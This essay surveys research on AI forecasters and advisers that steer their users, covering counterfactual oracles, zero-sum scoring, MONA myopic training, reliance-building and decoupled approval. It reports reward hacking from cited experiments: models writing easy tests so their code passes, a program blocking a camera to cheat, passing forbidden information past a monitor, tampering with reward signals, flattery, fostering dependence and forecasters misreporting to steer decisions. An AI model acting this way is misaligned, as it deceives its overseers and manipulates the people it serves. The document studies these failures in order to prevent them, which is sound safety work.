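Holtman's version needs no real erasures. The system has a model of the world in which its answers sometimes go unread, finds the answer that would score best in that model, and gives that answer in the real world, where people always read it. In his comments on the LCDT post, Holtman compares this approach with LCDT, which cuts the last causal link before a person's decision. A counterfactual oracle cuts the first link instead, so nobody has to label the agents further along. The oracle can also still rank answers, because a forecast can be accurate even if no one reads it.

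### Several oracles at once

A second oracle can undo the design. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users never to put the same question to another oracle after the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle may forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Hudson and Treutlein doubt that users would follow this advice. People who want an answer will ask again, perhaps in different words, and the first oracle's training will then include cases where an answer on the topic influenced events.

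They imagine OpenAI and Google DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. In the numerical example, suppose that when one oracle's forecast goes unread, people rely on the other's. The first oracle must then forecast the outcome given the second's published answer, and the second must do the same in reverse:

x₁ = 2 + 0.5 · x₂ and x₂ = 2 + 0.5 · x₁

The only solution is x₁ = x₂ = 4. Both oracles work as designed, and together they give the self-fulfilling answer that each was supposed to avoid. If several self-fulfilling answers existed, the pair could give any of them.

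If an oracle is asked to assume that it doesn't exist, the problem recurs, because people in that imagined world would still want an answer and would build another oracle to get it. The oracle could instead assume a world in which oracles are impossible, but Hudson and Treutlein know of no way to train for that. Such a world might also differ too much from ours to be useful. For instance, it could produce good research on AI safety but not a good policy for delaying advanced AI.

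They see more promise in having the oracle make its forecast as if a simpler oracle, which always gives the same answer, had replaced it. If that fixed answer is 2, the oracle forecasts what would happen after people read a 2, and answers 3. The outcome is then 3.5, so the error is 0.5, down from 1 for the fixed answer. Using 3 as the fixed answer would reduce the error to 0.25. Each improvement in accuracy moves the answer closer to 4.

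### Why past data does not settle the matter

Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing it. They regard this as equivalent to following LCDT. Such an oracle ignores both its influence on other people and the fact that copies of itself will probably give the same answer. An oracle that took its copies into account could cooperate with them to influence events, even if it cared about only one question at a time.

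Training an oracle on records of the past does not guarantee consequence-blindness. The oracle's answers cannot affect events that have already happened, so it gets no practice at influencing the world. For the same reason, training cannot show what it would do if it had the chance. In the numerical example, every past record shows an outcome of 2. One oracle might learn to predict what will happen, and another to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Both answer 2 on every record, so their training errors are identical and give no basis for favouring either. Once people read their answers, the first oracle's answer changes to 4 and the second's stays at 2.

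More records of the same kind would not distinguish them, but erasures can, because they include questions on which the answer would have had an effect if anyone had seen it. Hudson and Treutlein think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and say nobody currently knows how to make it more likely through training.

They are somewhat more hopeful about a weaker property, that the oracle has no preference between announcing 80% and announcing 30%. An oracle that just reports its estimates has this property. It also needs less computation than one that searches for the answer with the best expected score, which must make the same estimates and then compare them. The extra computation doesn't improve scores on past data, so training may well favour the simpler oracle.

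*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) examines where such an oracle ends up if it correctly models its own influence. The oracle adjusts its answer to match its expectations, but never picks an answer in order to change them. For example, it might start from an answer of 0 and expect an outcome of 2. If it answers 2, it must expect 3, and if it answers 3, it must expect 3.5. It continues towards 4, the self-fulfilling answer, which it approaches without aiming for it. When there are several self-fulfilling answers, the result depends on the starting point and on how the oracle searches.

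Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than optimising the effect, because the answers reflect the oracle's actual predictions and no goal determines which possible future comes about. However, they note that developers could accidentally reintroduce the goal by trying many training methods and keeping whichever gives the best accuracy over time, much as Krueger and colleagues found with population-based training.

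How a predictor was trained doesn't guarantee what it does afterwards, and this matters a great deal. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using language models to predict, for example, what a trustworthy human researcher would write. They assume that the model makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never chooses one to make later predictions easier. If we know only that a model was trained to predict, they write, "there is nothing we can safely do with it". Bengio and colleagues' disinterested predictor also has to deal with self-fulfilling answers.

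### Forecasts for each option

A forecaster could instead say what will happen under each option, for example, "if you replace the pump, the chance of a stoppage is 2%, and if you wait, it is 20%". A forecast changes events through what people do in response, so specifying the response removes that influence. But the forecaster can now influence which option people choose.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates both problems with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because any forecast above 70% brings extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or lower leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 70%, at which the patient gets no extra care. Its expected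 squared error is 0.13, compared with 0.65 for a forecast of 90%.

Suppose now that the forecaster gives a probability of death for each option, and is scored only on the option the staff choose. If it honestly reports 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the staff provide the care, and the expected error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it reports 90% without care and 95% with it, the staff withhold the care, and the expected error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false report scores better because death without care is easier to predict than survival with it.

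Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no *symmetric* scoring rule always gives a single forecaster a reason to be honest if the decision-maker simply takes the option that looks best. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so they do not encode which ones people want.

The numbers in the example could describe two contractors, A with a 50% chance of finishing on time and B with a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so scores are negative and higher is better. If the forecaster is honest, the manager hires A, and the forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If it reports 20% for A and is honest about B, the manager hires B, and its expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56. The forecaster scores better by misreporting A because B's failures are more predictable, and the manager gets the worse contractor.

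The theorem can be avoided, but each method has a drawback. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that a single expert can have a strict incentive to be honest if the decision-maker picks at random and every option has some chance of being chosen. Hudson objects that people can't credibly commit to options that are bad enough, such as withholding care that a patient needs. Chen and colleagues also consider asking the expert only for a recommendation, which can elicit the best action for many kinds of preferences. Hudson describes a related scheme in which the decision-maker rewards the expert in proportion to how well things turn out. This requires the decision-maker to put a number on how good each outcome is, which people often find difficult. It also makes the adviser's reward depend on the decision-maker's choice, which an outcome-blind rule is meant to prevent.

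### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters in a zero-sum contest. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster gains nothing by persuading the manager to take a more predictable option, because that helps its rivals as much as itself.

When forecasters disagree, the manager in Hudson's main version believes the most favourable forecast for each option and then takes the option that looks best. The table applies this rule to the two contractors and forecasters 1 and 2. In the first three rows, both forecasters correctly report 25% for contractor B.

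| Reports | Contractor hired | Score of forecaster 1 | Score of forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 50% for A | A | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster 1 reports 20% for A, forecaster 2 reports 50% | A | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Both report 20% for A | B | 0 | 0 |
| Both report 50% for A, but forecaster 1 reports 60% for B | B | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The third row is the lie that benefited a single forecaster. With two forecasters, it leaves both at zero, and either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A instead, because the manager would then believe the higher number and hire A. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the manager makes the choice they would have made if they had known the truth. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this property must be zero-sum in this way, so developers are unlikely to achieve the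 property by accident.

The guarantee assumes, among other things, that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In the fourth row, one mistaken forecaster loses points for overrating B, but the manager still hires the wrong contractor. The manager must also be willing to ignore the less favourable forecast, although with two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works if the manager's preferences are reasonably consistent. Two copies of the same model cannot both raise their scores by colluding, because their scores always sum to zero. But if both cared about something other than their scores, such as getting pumps replaced, they could agree on the forecasts in the third row without losing points.

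Forecasts for the options that the manager rejects are less reliable. A forecaster has no reason to lie about those options, but usually has no strict incentive to be accurate either. Hudson describes a decision rule that would create this incentive by having the manager always pick an option on which the forecasters disagree. But if the forecasts contain even slight errors, that rule picks options more or less at random.

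Hudson tested the method with small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. The baseline training procedure deliberately let the forecaster raise its score by influencing the decision. That forecaster became more accurate about the action the simulated decision-maker took but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving.

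In a second experiment, Hudson started with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced this manipulation faster and further than training in which influence earned no reward. The two forecasts therefore did not have to be identical for the training to help. The experiments used no language models or human decision-makers.

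The method changes the adviser's job from choosing facts to giving forecasts, and it works best when the options are specific. Hudson gives the example of a diner choosing between restaurants. If the forecaster predicts how much the diner will enjoy each restaurant without specifying the dish, a gloomy forecast can come true by leading the diner to order something cheap. "If you replace the pump" likewise leaves open which model the manager buys and who installs it. The manager can search a long list of specific combinations by splitting it in half, asking which half contains the best option, and repeating, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons. Somebody must still decide which outcomes the forecasts cover. A forecast of stoppages alone would favour replacing the pump, and a forecast of this year's spending alone would favour waiting, even if both were honest.

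## Does short-sighted training stop an adviser from steering?

An adviser can influence a listener over a long time. For example, it might worry a manager on Monday so that its recommendation of a new pump is well received on Friday. Training that counts Friday's rating when judging Monday's message rewards this. Myopic training removes that reward by giving each message credit only for its own immediate rating, but it also removes the reward for the planning that good advice takes.

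*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way around this problem. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training optimizes only one step ahead, while an overseer who thinks further ahead supplies part of the reward. Rohin Shah, the senior author, traces the idea to Christiano's earlier writing about systems that act on a person's approval.

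### How MONA gives credit

Reinforcement learning ordinarily credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow. If the rewards in a conversation are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, ordinary training favours the first message with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At 0.95, a reward loses 5% of its weight with each round of delay. Myopic training sets γ to 0, so only r₁ remains. MONA then adds a term for approval:

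r₁ + A₁

Here A₁ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what the first message led to, of how much that message improved the prospects for the rest of the conversation. In *MONA*, the blog post that introduced the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that a system can gain foresight in two ways. It can learn through training which early actions bring later rewards, or a person can decide in advance which actions look useful and reward those. MONA uses the second method.

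For example, the plant manager might ask about a routine inspection on Monday and about the ageing pump on Friday, and rate both answers. On Monday, the manager rates a plain answer 0.8 and an answer that dwells on breakdowns 0.7. On Friday, the adviser recommends a new pump, and the manager rates this 0.9 if worried and 0.6 if calm. Ordinary training with γ close to 1 adds the two ratings, which gives about 1.4 for the plain Monday answer and 1.6 for the worrying one, so the adviser learns to worry the manager on Monday. Myopic training counts only Monday's rating, so the adviser learns to give the plain answer. Under MONA, the worrying answer would score higher only if the overseer thought it useful enough to make up the 0.1 difference in Monday's ratings.

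Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about *control incentives*. A system has a control incentive over an event if it could raise its score by controlling that event directly. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the incentive exists exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the system's decision, through the event, to something that counts towards its score. An ordinary system has a control incentive over every state and reward after its action, while a MONA system has one only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. In the example, Friday's rating doesn't count towards Monday's choice, so the adviser has no incentive on Monday to control the manager's mood on Friday.

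The theorem covers only what training rewards. Messages that each look best to the overseer might still add up to manipulation by accident. A system that has picked up a goal, such as getting pumps replaced, might also choose a message now that commits it to that goal later. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a shorter horizon always rules out long schemes. In one small decision problem they constructed, a system that looks one step ahead happens to take the path with a total reward of 91, while a system that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. A short-sighted system could also enter a long scheme by chance, though they consider this much less dangerous than a system deliberately searching for one.

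### The test-writing and camera experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the correct output. A fixed copy of the same model rated each test for validity and correctness but did not check whether the tests together covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. It could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but too easy, such as ten tests with the same answer, and then writing a program that always gave that answer.

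Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems, kept 500 others for evaluation, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. The model was already so good at these problems that training could have improved it little, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted as reward for writing the tests. Shah sums up MONA's rule as "don't propagate rewards backwards in time".

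With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. Its programs did well on those tests and badly on the high-quality tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the researchers' tests. Both versions wrote easy tests at some point during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

The second experiment was a toy game of up to 50 moves on a 4 × 4 grid. A program earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. Its designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the program can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. For the approval signal, the researchers calculated how good each position would be for a program that behaved as intended.

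*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates extracted from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, the program cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also found that MONA can remove the habit from a program that always cheats, about as quickly as it teaches the task from scratch.

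Both parts of the method mattered in the game. Without approval, a program that looked only one move ahead did not learn the task at all. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the program needed to look several moves ahead to play well, and looking further ahead made cheating more likely. In a third test, ordinary training taught a model to get forbidden information past a monitor, but MONA did not.

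The experiments show that giving credit only one step at a time can prevent a planned trick that an overseer would have missed. But the longest language-model task had only two steps, and no human listener took part. Because the researchers designed all the tasks so that cheating would appear, the results don't show how often ordinary training would produce it in other tasks.

### What if the approval is learned, or depends on results?

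The approval in the camera game came from a calculation of ideal play, which no real overseer could supply. Heath replaced it with two simple statistical models, one estimating how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to belong to cheating. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best program trained on this signal never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

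This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. A program that fails at nearly everything also gets little chance to cheat. Longer training might have produced good play or brought the cheating back.

Heath left approval based on actual results to future work, but Farquhar and colleagues had tried one version of it in their monitored test. After each first step, a frozen copy of the model finished the task and the result served as approval, and the cheating came back. The model no longer gained by cooperating with its own later self, but it could still gain by influencing the frozen copy.

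I think this is the most important result for advice because the person who receives the adviser's message, like the frozen copy, finishes the task. If the overseer waits to see what the person does before rating the message, the adviser earns approval for influencing that person, even if training optimizes only one step ahead.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval from safest to least safe. The table applies most of their ranking to the pump adviser, with a maintenance engineer as overseer.

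| How the engineer rates a message | How the adviser could still gain by cheating |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the engineer took over from there | Making the message look better to the engineer than it is |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the adviser carries on | The same, with more room for plans that the engineer could judge but not carry out |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, how things will turn out | Using effects that the forecaster foresees and the engineer would have objected to |
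| Lets a person act on it in a simulation and scores the result | Nudging that person towards a high-scoring result |
| Waits to see what happens at the plant | Anything that ordinary training would reward |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases, and their main experiments used that type of approval. In the discussion under the blog post, Shah suggests a relaxation for systems that operate a computer, letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. That seems harmless when the result is a web page opening after a click. For an adviser, the immediate result is the manager's reply, so the same relaxation would let the manager's reaction influence the rating.

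### The overseer's own preferences

Even with approval given entirely in advance, MONA does not make an adviser outcome-blind. The overseer rates how useful a message will be, and a message about the pump is useful mainly because of the decision it leads to. Suppose the engineer thinks that replacing the pump is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.6, and correctly predicts that the manager will replace it with probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 after the three types of message. The approval is then

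- 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 for two facts that favour replacing,
- 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 for one fact on each side,
- 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 for two facts that favour waiting.

An adviser trained on these ratings learns to send two facts for replacing. It still steers the manager, but towards the engineer's preferred decision.

MONA does prevent steering by methods that the engineer doesn't foresee. Suppose that, for some obscure reason, nearly every manager who hears about both the failure at the other plant and the cheaper model replaces the pump at once. Training that rewarded replacements would teach the adviser to use this pair. But the engineer expects the pair to leave the manager undecided and gives it 0.80, so MONA doesn't train the adviser to favour it over the others.

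To make the adviser outcome-blind, its developers would have to ask the engineer to rate only how relevant the facts are and to ignore the likely decision. This would lose much of the foresight MONA is meant to supply. The engineer may also struggle to ignore the decision, since someone who is sure the pump needs replacing will probably find the vibration more relevant than the last inspection.

The adviser can also gain by misleading the engineer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA system still has an incentive to convince a human rater that an action will turn out well. They suggest having the system explain its action before the rating, but warn that this makes single-step cheating more likely. An explanation to the engineer is also advice, so the adviser again has to choose which true things to include.

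The length of a step also matters. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. A reply is a natural step for an adviser, but a forty-page report is also a single reply. The adviser can worry the reader in the first chapter and recommend the pump in the last, all within one step.

Relying on short steps and human foresight also limits what a system can learn. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that top players at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. But MONA can do better than copying an expert. They prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do after each possible action, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. In 2025 they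 advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring was enough for those, but to study it for much more capable ones.

### Is this just training on human ratings?

Developers already train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) notes that this standard method rewards individual responses, not the quality of a whole conversation. So a reader could reasonably ask what MONA adds.

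The MONA paper largely accepts the comparison. It describes rating single replies as another form of myopic training on approval, and considers this safer than training on the final results of long tasks. According to the paper, MONA's advantage is that developers can let a system learn from real results over a few steps and use approval for everything beyond them. In the camera game, the paper moves gradually from fully myopic training to ordinary training by changing the number of moves over which real rewards count. This flexibility is of little use to an outcome-blind adviser, because the real results of the next few steps include what the listener says and does.

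For chatbots, MONA is mainly an argument against replacing ratings of single replies with rewards for whole conversations. Developers are under pressure to make that change because a chatbot that plans across a conversation can be more useful. *Prompt reinforcing* pursues the same aim without changing the model. It repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, using feedback on its conversations with real or simulated users. A model trained myopically could therefore still end up with instructions selected for their long-run effect on users.

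### Why flattery survives

Myopic training does not stop an adviser from flattering the user in a single answer, because the reward for flattery comes immediately. Farquhar and colleagues give this as their main example of a problem that MONA cannot solve. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, chatbots learned to please simulated users in conversations of only one or two turns.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, attributes flattery to ratings that cover only a single session. It describes a widely reported case in which a chatbot kept reinforcing a user's sense of progress and urgency over days of continuous conversation, while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. A chatbot can cause this without planning ahead, just by giving the most gratifying reply each time.

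If the engineer rated the messages instead of the manager, the adviser would no longer be rewarded for flattering the manager, though it could still learn to flatter the engineer. Liang and others propose showing raters the simulated consequences of a reply before they rate it, so that pleasant but harmful advice looks less attractive. Farquhar and colleagues object that this makes the reward depend on results, and so risks bringing back multi-step cheating. They would rather help overseers judge single replies better.

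Developers of advisers can hide the consequences of advice from raters, who will then miss some bad advice, or show them the consequences, in which case they will reward influence over the listener. Simulated consequences might be a reasonable compromise for an adviser that is too weak to exploit them, but this needs testing.

### When it pays to build reliance

An adviser can also prepare a listener without pushing any particular decision, by encouraging them to follow its advice in general. Oberman's example is an assistant that gives driving directions. It is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can't find the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

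Oberman's model describes *reliance* with a single number ε, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the adviser's messages. In each round, the person acts on the message with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes to

ε_next = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) makes growth slow down as reliance approaches 100%.

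In each round the adviser chooses between a maximally helpful answer, which builds no reliance, and a slightly less useful message that encourages dependence. The second message lowers the adviser's immediate approval by c. A person who relies on the adviser questions its answers less and rates them higher, which raises its approval by α · ε in each round. Encouraging dependence therefore reduces approval now and increases it in every later round.

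Take α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, and start from zero reliance. One dependence-building message costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. With discounting, the later gains are worth

0.01 · (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.01 · γ / (1 − γ)

This exceeds 0.1 when γ is above 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.909. The general threshold is c / (αη + c(1 − δ)). An adviser with a discount factor below this threshold always does best by simply answering, and one with a higher discount factor does best by building reliance first.

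At γ = 0.95 the gain in an endless relationship is 0.19, so building reliance pays. Suppose, however, that a reset returns reliance to zero at the end of each session. In a session of 15 rounds, the first message has only 14 later rounds in which to pay off, and the gain is 0.097, just under the cost. With 16 rounds the gain is 0.102, just over it. Oberman's formulas give the following best policies:

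| Rounds per session | Dependence-building messages | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 60 | 34 | 29% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

The sharp change between 15 and 16 rounds amounts to only a single message and 1% reliance. The risk is larger in much longer relationships. With γ = 0.99 and no limit on rounds, the best policy keeps building reliance until it reaches about 90%.

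### What the model assumes

A fully myopic adviser considers only the current round (γ = 0), so in this model it never builds reliance. This result depends on the assumption that dependence-building messages earn slightly lower ratings than others. If the ratings were equal, c and the threshold would both be zero. If dependence-building messages earned higher ratings, as flattery did in the simulations, even a fully myopic adviser would send them.

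Oberman also assumes that people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly. The numbers in the example are illustrative, not measurements of real users, so 15 rounds is not a recommended session limit.

The model simplifies people in other ways. They either follow a message or ignore it, and never use it to form their own plan, as a driver might after guessing from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. A single number represents all their trust, although someone may trust an assistant about routes but not about medicine. Oberman also leaves out changes in what people want, which matter a lot when the advice is about something like a career or a relationship.

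### Caps and resets

Oberman shows that checking an adviser's influence once, before release, gives no lasting protection, because a person may ignore the adviser on the first day and follow it a year later. Limiting each message's effect to the person's current level of reliance doesn't help either, because in the model no message can have a larger effect than that, and the limit rises as reliance grows.

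A *cap* holds reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. It limits how much the person can lose of what they could have secured by their own choices. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person and the discount factor is 0.95, the most they can have in total is 20. With a cap of 2%, the loss of what they can still secure is at most 0.02 / 0.05² = 8. This bound is loose, since the loss at 2% reliance in Oberman's simplest example is only 0.4. With a cap of 5%, the bound is uninformative because it reaches 20, the most the person can have.

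A cap on reliance doesn't remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance up to the limit, and it can't repair earlier damage. If the adviser keeps recommending something irreversible and the person has a 2% chance of following the recommendation each round, the probability that the damage has happened after 100 rounds is 87%. It is also unclear who would enforce the cap, because, as Oberman points out, an institution consists of people who may themselves rely on the adviser.

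A *reset*, such as wiping the assistant's memory after each session, removes the incentive to build reliance if sessions are short enough. But it does little to limit the adviser's influence within a session, which matters if the adviser has another reason to seek influence. In 15 rounds with η = 0.01, an adviser that always encouraged dependence could raise reliance from 0 to 13%, or from 50% to 57% if the user trusted it from the start.

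A reset also works only if the person's reliance falls between sessions. The manager still remembers earlier sessions after the adviser's memory is wiped, and a manager who found the adviser helpful yesterday will probably trust it today. Myopic training doesn't depend on reliance falling, because it limits which rewards count in training. But developers could undo that limit by choosing between versions of the adviser according to how many users come back after a month.

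Both safeguards make the adviser less useful. A cap limits good influence as much as bad, so a manager will sometimes ignore a warning about the pump that they should have followed. A reset removes the history that helps an adviser understand a long-running problem, so the manager has to explain the pump's past again each time. Neither safeguard prevents people's own skills from fading. A manager who has not read a vibration report for five years may be unable to judge one, even if they have stopped relying on the adviser.

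## Does it help to rate a different message from the one delivered?

Myopic training still rewards flattery. One remedy is to have the listener rate a different message from the one they received. If flattery puts the listener in a generous mood, that mood raises the other message's rating, so the flattering message gets no special credit for it.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind developed this method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) to prevent *tampering*, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its own feedback. One of their examples is a personal assistant that learns to change its user's preferences so that the user is easier to satisfy.

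### Drawing two messages

Ordinary training on approval rewards the message that the adviser delivered. *Decoupled approval* works as follows:

1. The adviser draws a message and delivers it.
2. It independently draws another message, using the same probabilities, and submits this one for rating only.
3. The overseer rates the submitted message, possibly after the delivered one has had its effect.
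4. Training changes the probability of the submitted message and ignores the delivered one.

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for *approval-directed* agents, which choose whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it. The overseer can rate an action that the agent never takes. Uesato and colleagues added the rule that the rated action and the action taken are drawn separately from the same probabilities. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues describe the method as closely related to counterfactual oracles, which learn only from answers that nobody reads.

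Suppose an adviser can send either a helpful message that deserves a rating of 0.8 or a flattering one that deserves 0.5. A listener who has just received the flattering message rates every message 0.5 higher than it deserves.

| Delivered | Rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 0.8 |
| Helpful | Flattering | 0.5 |
| Flattering | Helpful | 1.3 |
| Flattering | Flattering | 1.0 |

Ordinary training always rates the delivered message, so it uses only the top and bottom rows and favors flattery, which scores 1.0 against 0.8 for the helpful message. Decoupled training uses all four rows. If the adviser flatters with probability q, the helpful message averages 0.8 + 0.5q and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.5q, so the helpful message scores 0.3 higher on average for any q.

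### Why the shift cancels

Uesato and colleagues prove this for *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly. They show that, on average, decoupled approval produces the same update that training would if nobody could tamper with the ratings (Proposition 7).

Write v for what the rated message deserves, c for the shift caused by the delivered message, and g for the change in the adviser's parameters that makes the rated message more likely. Each update is proportional to (v + c) · g, and its average is

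average of v · g + (average of c) × (average of g)

The average of c · g equals the average of c times the average of g, because the adviser drew the two messages independently. The average of g is zero, because probabilities must sum to one, so making one message more likely makes the others less likely overall. The term with c therefore averages to zero, and only the deserved ratings remain.

With two messages, the average push towards flattery is q(1 − q) times the difference between the flattering message's rating and the other's. At q = 0.5, ordinary training gives 0.25 × (1.0 − 0.8) = +0.05. Decoupled training gives 0.25 × (0.75 − 1.05) = −0.075, the same as the deserved ratings of 0.5 and 0.8 would give.

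The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every message. A rating scale with a maximum breaks this assumption. If the highest possible rating is 1, both messages get a 1 after the adviser delivers the flattering one, and the helpful message's lead shrinks to 0.3 × (1 − q). The helpful message still gets the higher average rating, but an adviser that flatters nearly all the time would be slow to learn to stop.

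The result also applies to one update at a time, with the adviser's probabilities held fixed. Pooling ratings from different periods can bring the problem back. Suppose an adviser flattered in 90% of its messages in March and 10% in April, and submitted the same number of messages for rating each month. Within each month, helpful messages average 0.3 higher than flattering ones. But most ratings of flattering messages come from March, when listeners gave higher ratings overall, and most ratings of helpful messages come from April. Over both months, flattering messages average 0.91 and helpful ones 0.89.

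Uesato and colleagues found this effect in a version of their method based on Q-learning, whose running estimates pool ratings in this way. They corrected it by giving more weight to actions that the system rarely submits for rating. They ran each method 100 times on a tiny test problem with one good action and one tampering action. With the correction, the system favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none without decoupling. A company that stored months of user ratings and trained on them together would need a similar correction.

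### The experiments with apples and blocks

The main experiments date from 2020 and used REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where a program moves through rooms and collects apples. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large one is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that opens when the program stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the program should gather the small ones first.

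In this world, the distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the score the program receives, so pushing a block changes that score. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score received ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

The approval signal came from another program, already trained on the true rewards, that estimated how good each action was. Its estimates did not account for tampering, because human overseers often miss it too.

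| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Direct access to the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

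The last row is a baseline for accidental block moves, since moving the blocks gave that program no advantage. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this baseline.

Short-sighted training on approval, the combination that MONA later used, cut tampering from 78% to 18%, and decoupling cut it by another 12 points. The program trained on approval alone moved a block only when it came across one during its task. The 12 points understate how relevant decoupling is to advisers, because an adviser comes across its rater in every conversation.

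In a second task, the researchers used an approval signal that did penalise tampering. Every method based on approval then tampered in at most 3% of episodes, and decoupling made no clear difference. Decoupling helped much more in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems where the possible corruption was large. Decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the approving program's score in all of these problems, while undecoupled ones did so in 35%.

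Each figure in the table averages only two training runs. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) also note in *REALab* that the simulation offers far fewer ways to tamper than the real world, and that its blocks are less closely tied to the task than people are. The approving program could not be persuaded of anything, so the experiments tested only corruption of the score on its way from the overseer to the learner. There seems to be no published test of the algorithm with a language model as the learner or with human raters.

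### When the rated message does the persuading

Decoupling removes one important incentive for an adviser to steer users. In Williams and colleagues' action-advice setting, users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and gave better ratings, so the chatbot learned to encourage it. If users had rated a separate message instead of the one delivered, their good mood would have raised the rating of any message equally, and the chatbot would have received no extra reward for encouraging the action.

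This holds only if the mood affects all messages alike. A manager who has just bought a pump may rate messages that favoured buying more highly than messages that favoured waiting, because they justify the purchase. Suppose the manager prefers messages on the side they chose by 0.2, and the adviser sends two facts for replacing with probability w and two facts for waiting otherwise. The manager buys with probability 0.1 + 0.8w, so the messages for replacing lead on average by

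0.2 × (0.1 + 0.8w) − 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.8w) = 0.32w − 0.16

The lead is positive when w is above one half. An adviser that starts with a slight lean towards either side gets pushed further that way, even though both messages deserve the same rating. It ends up pushing every manager to the same decision, although nobody chose which one.

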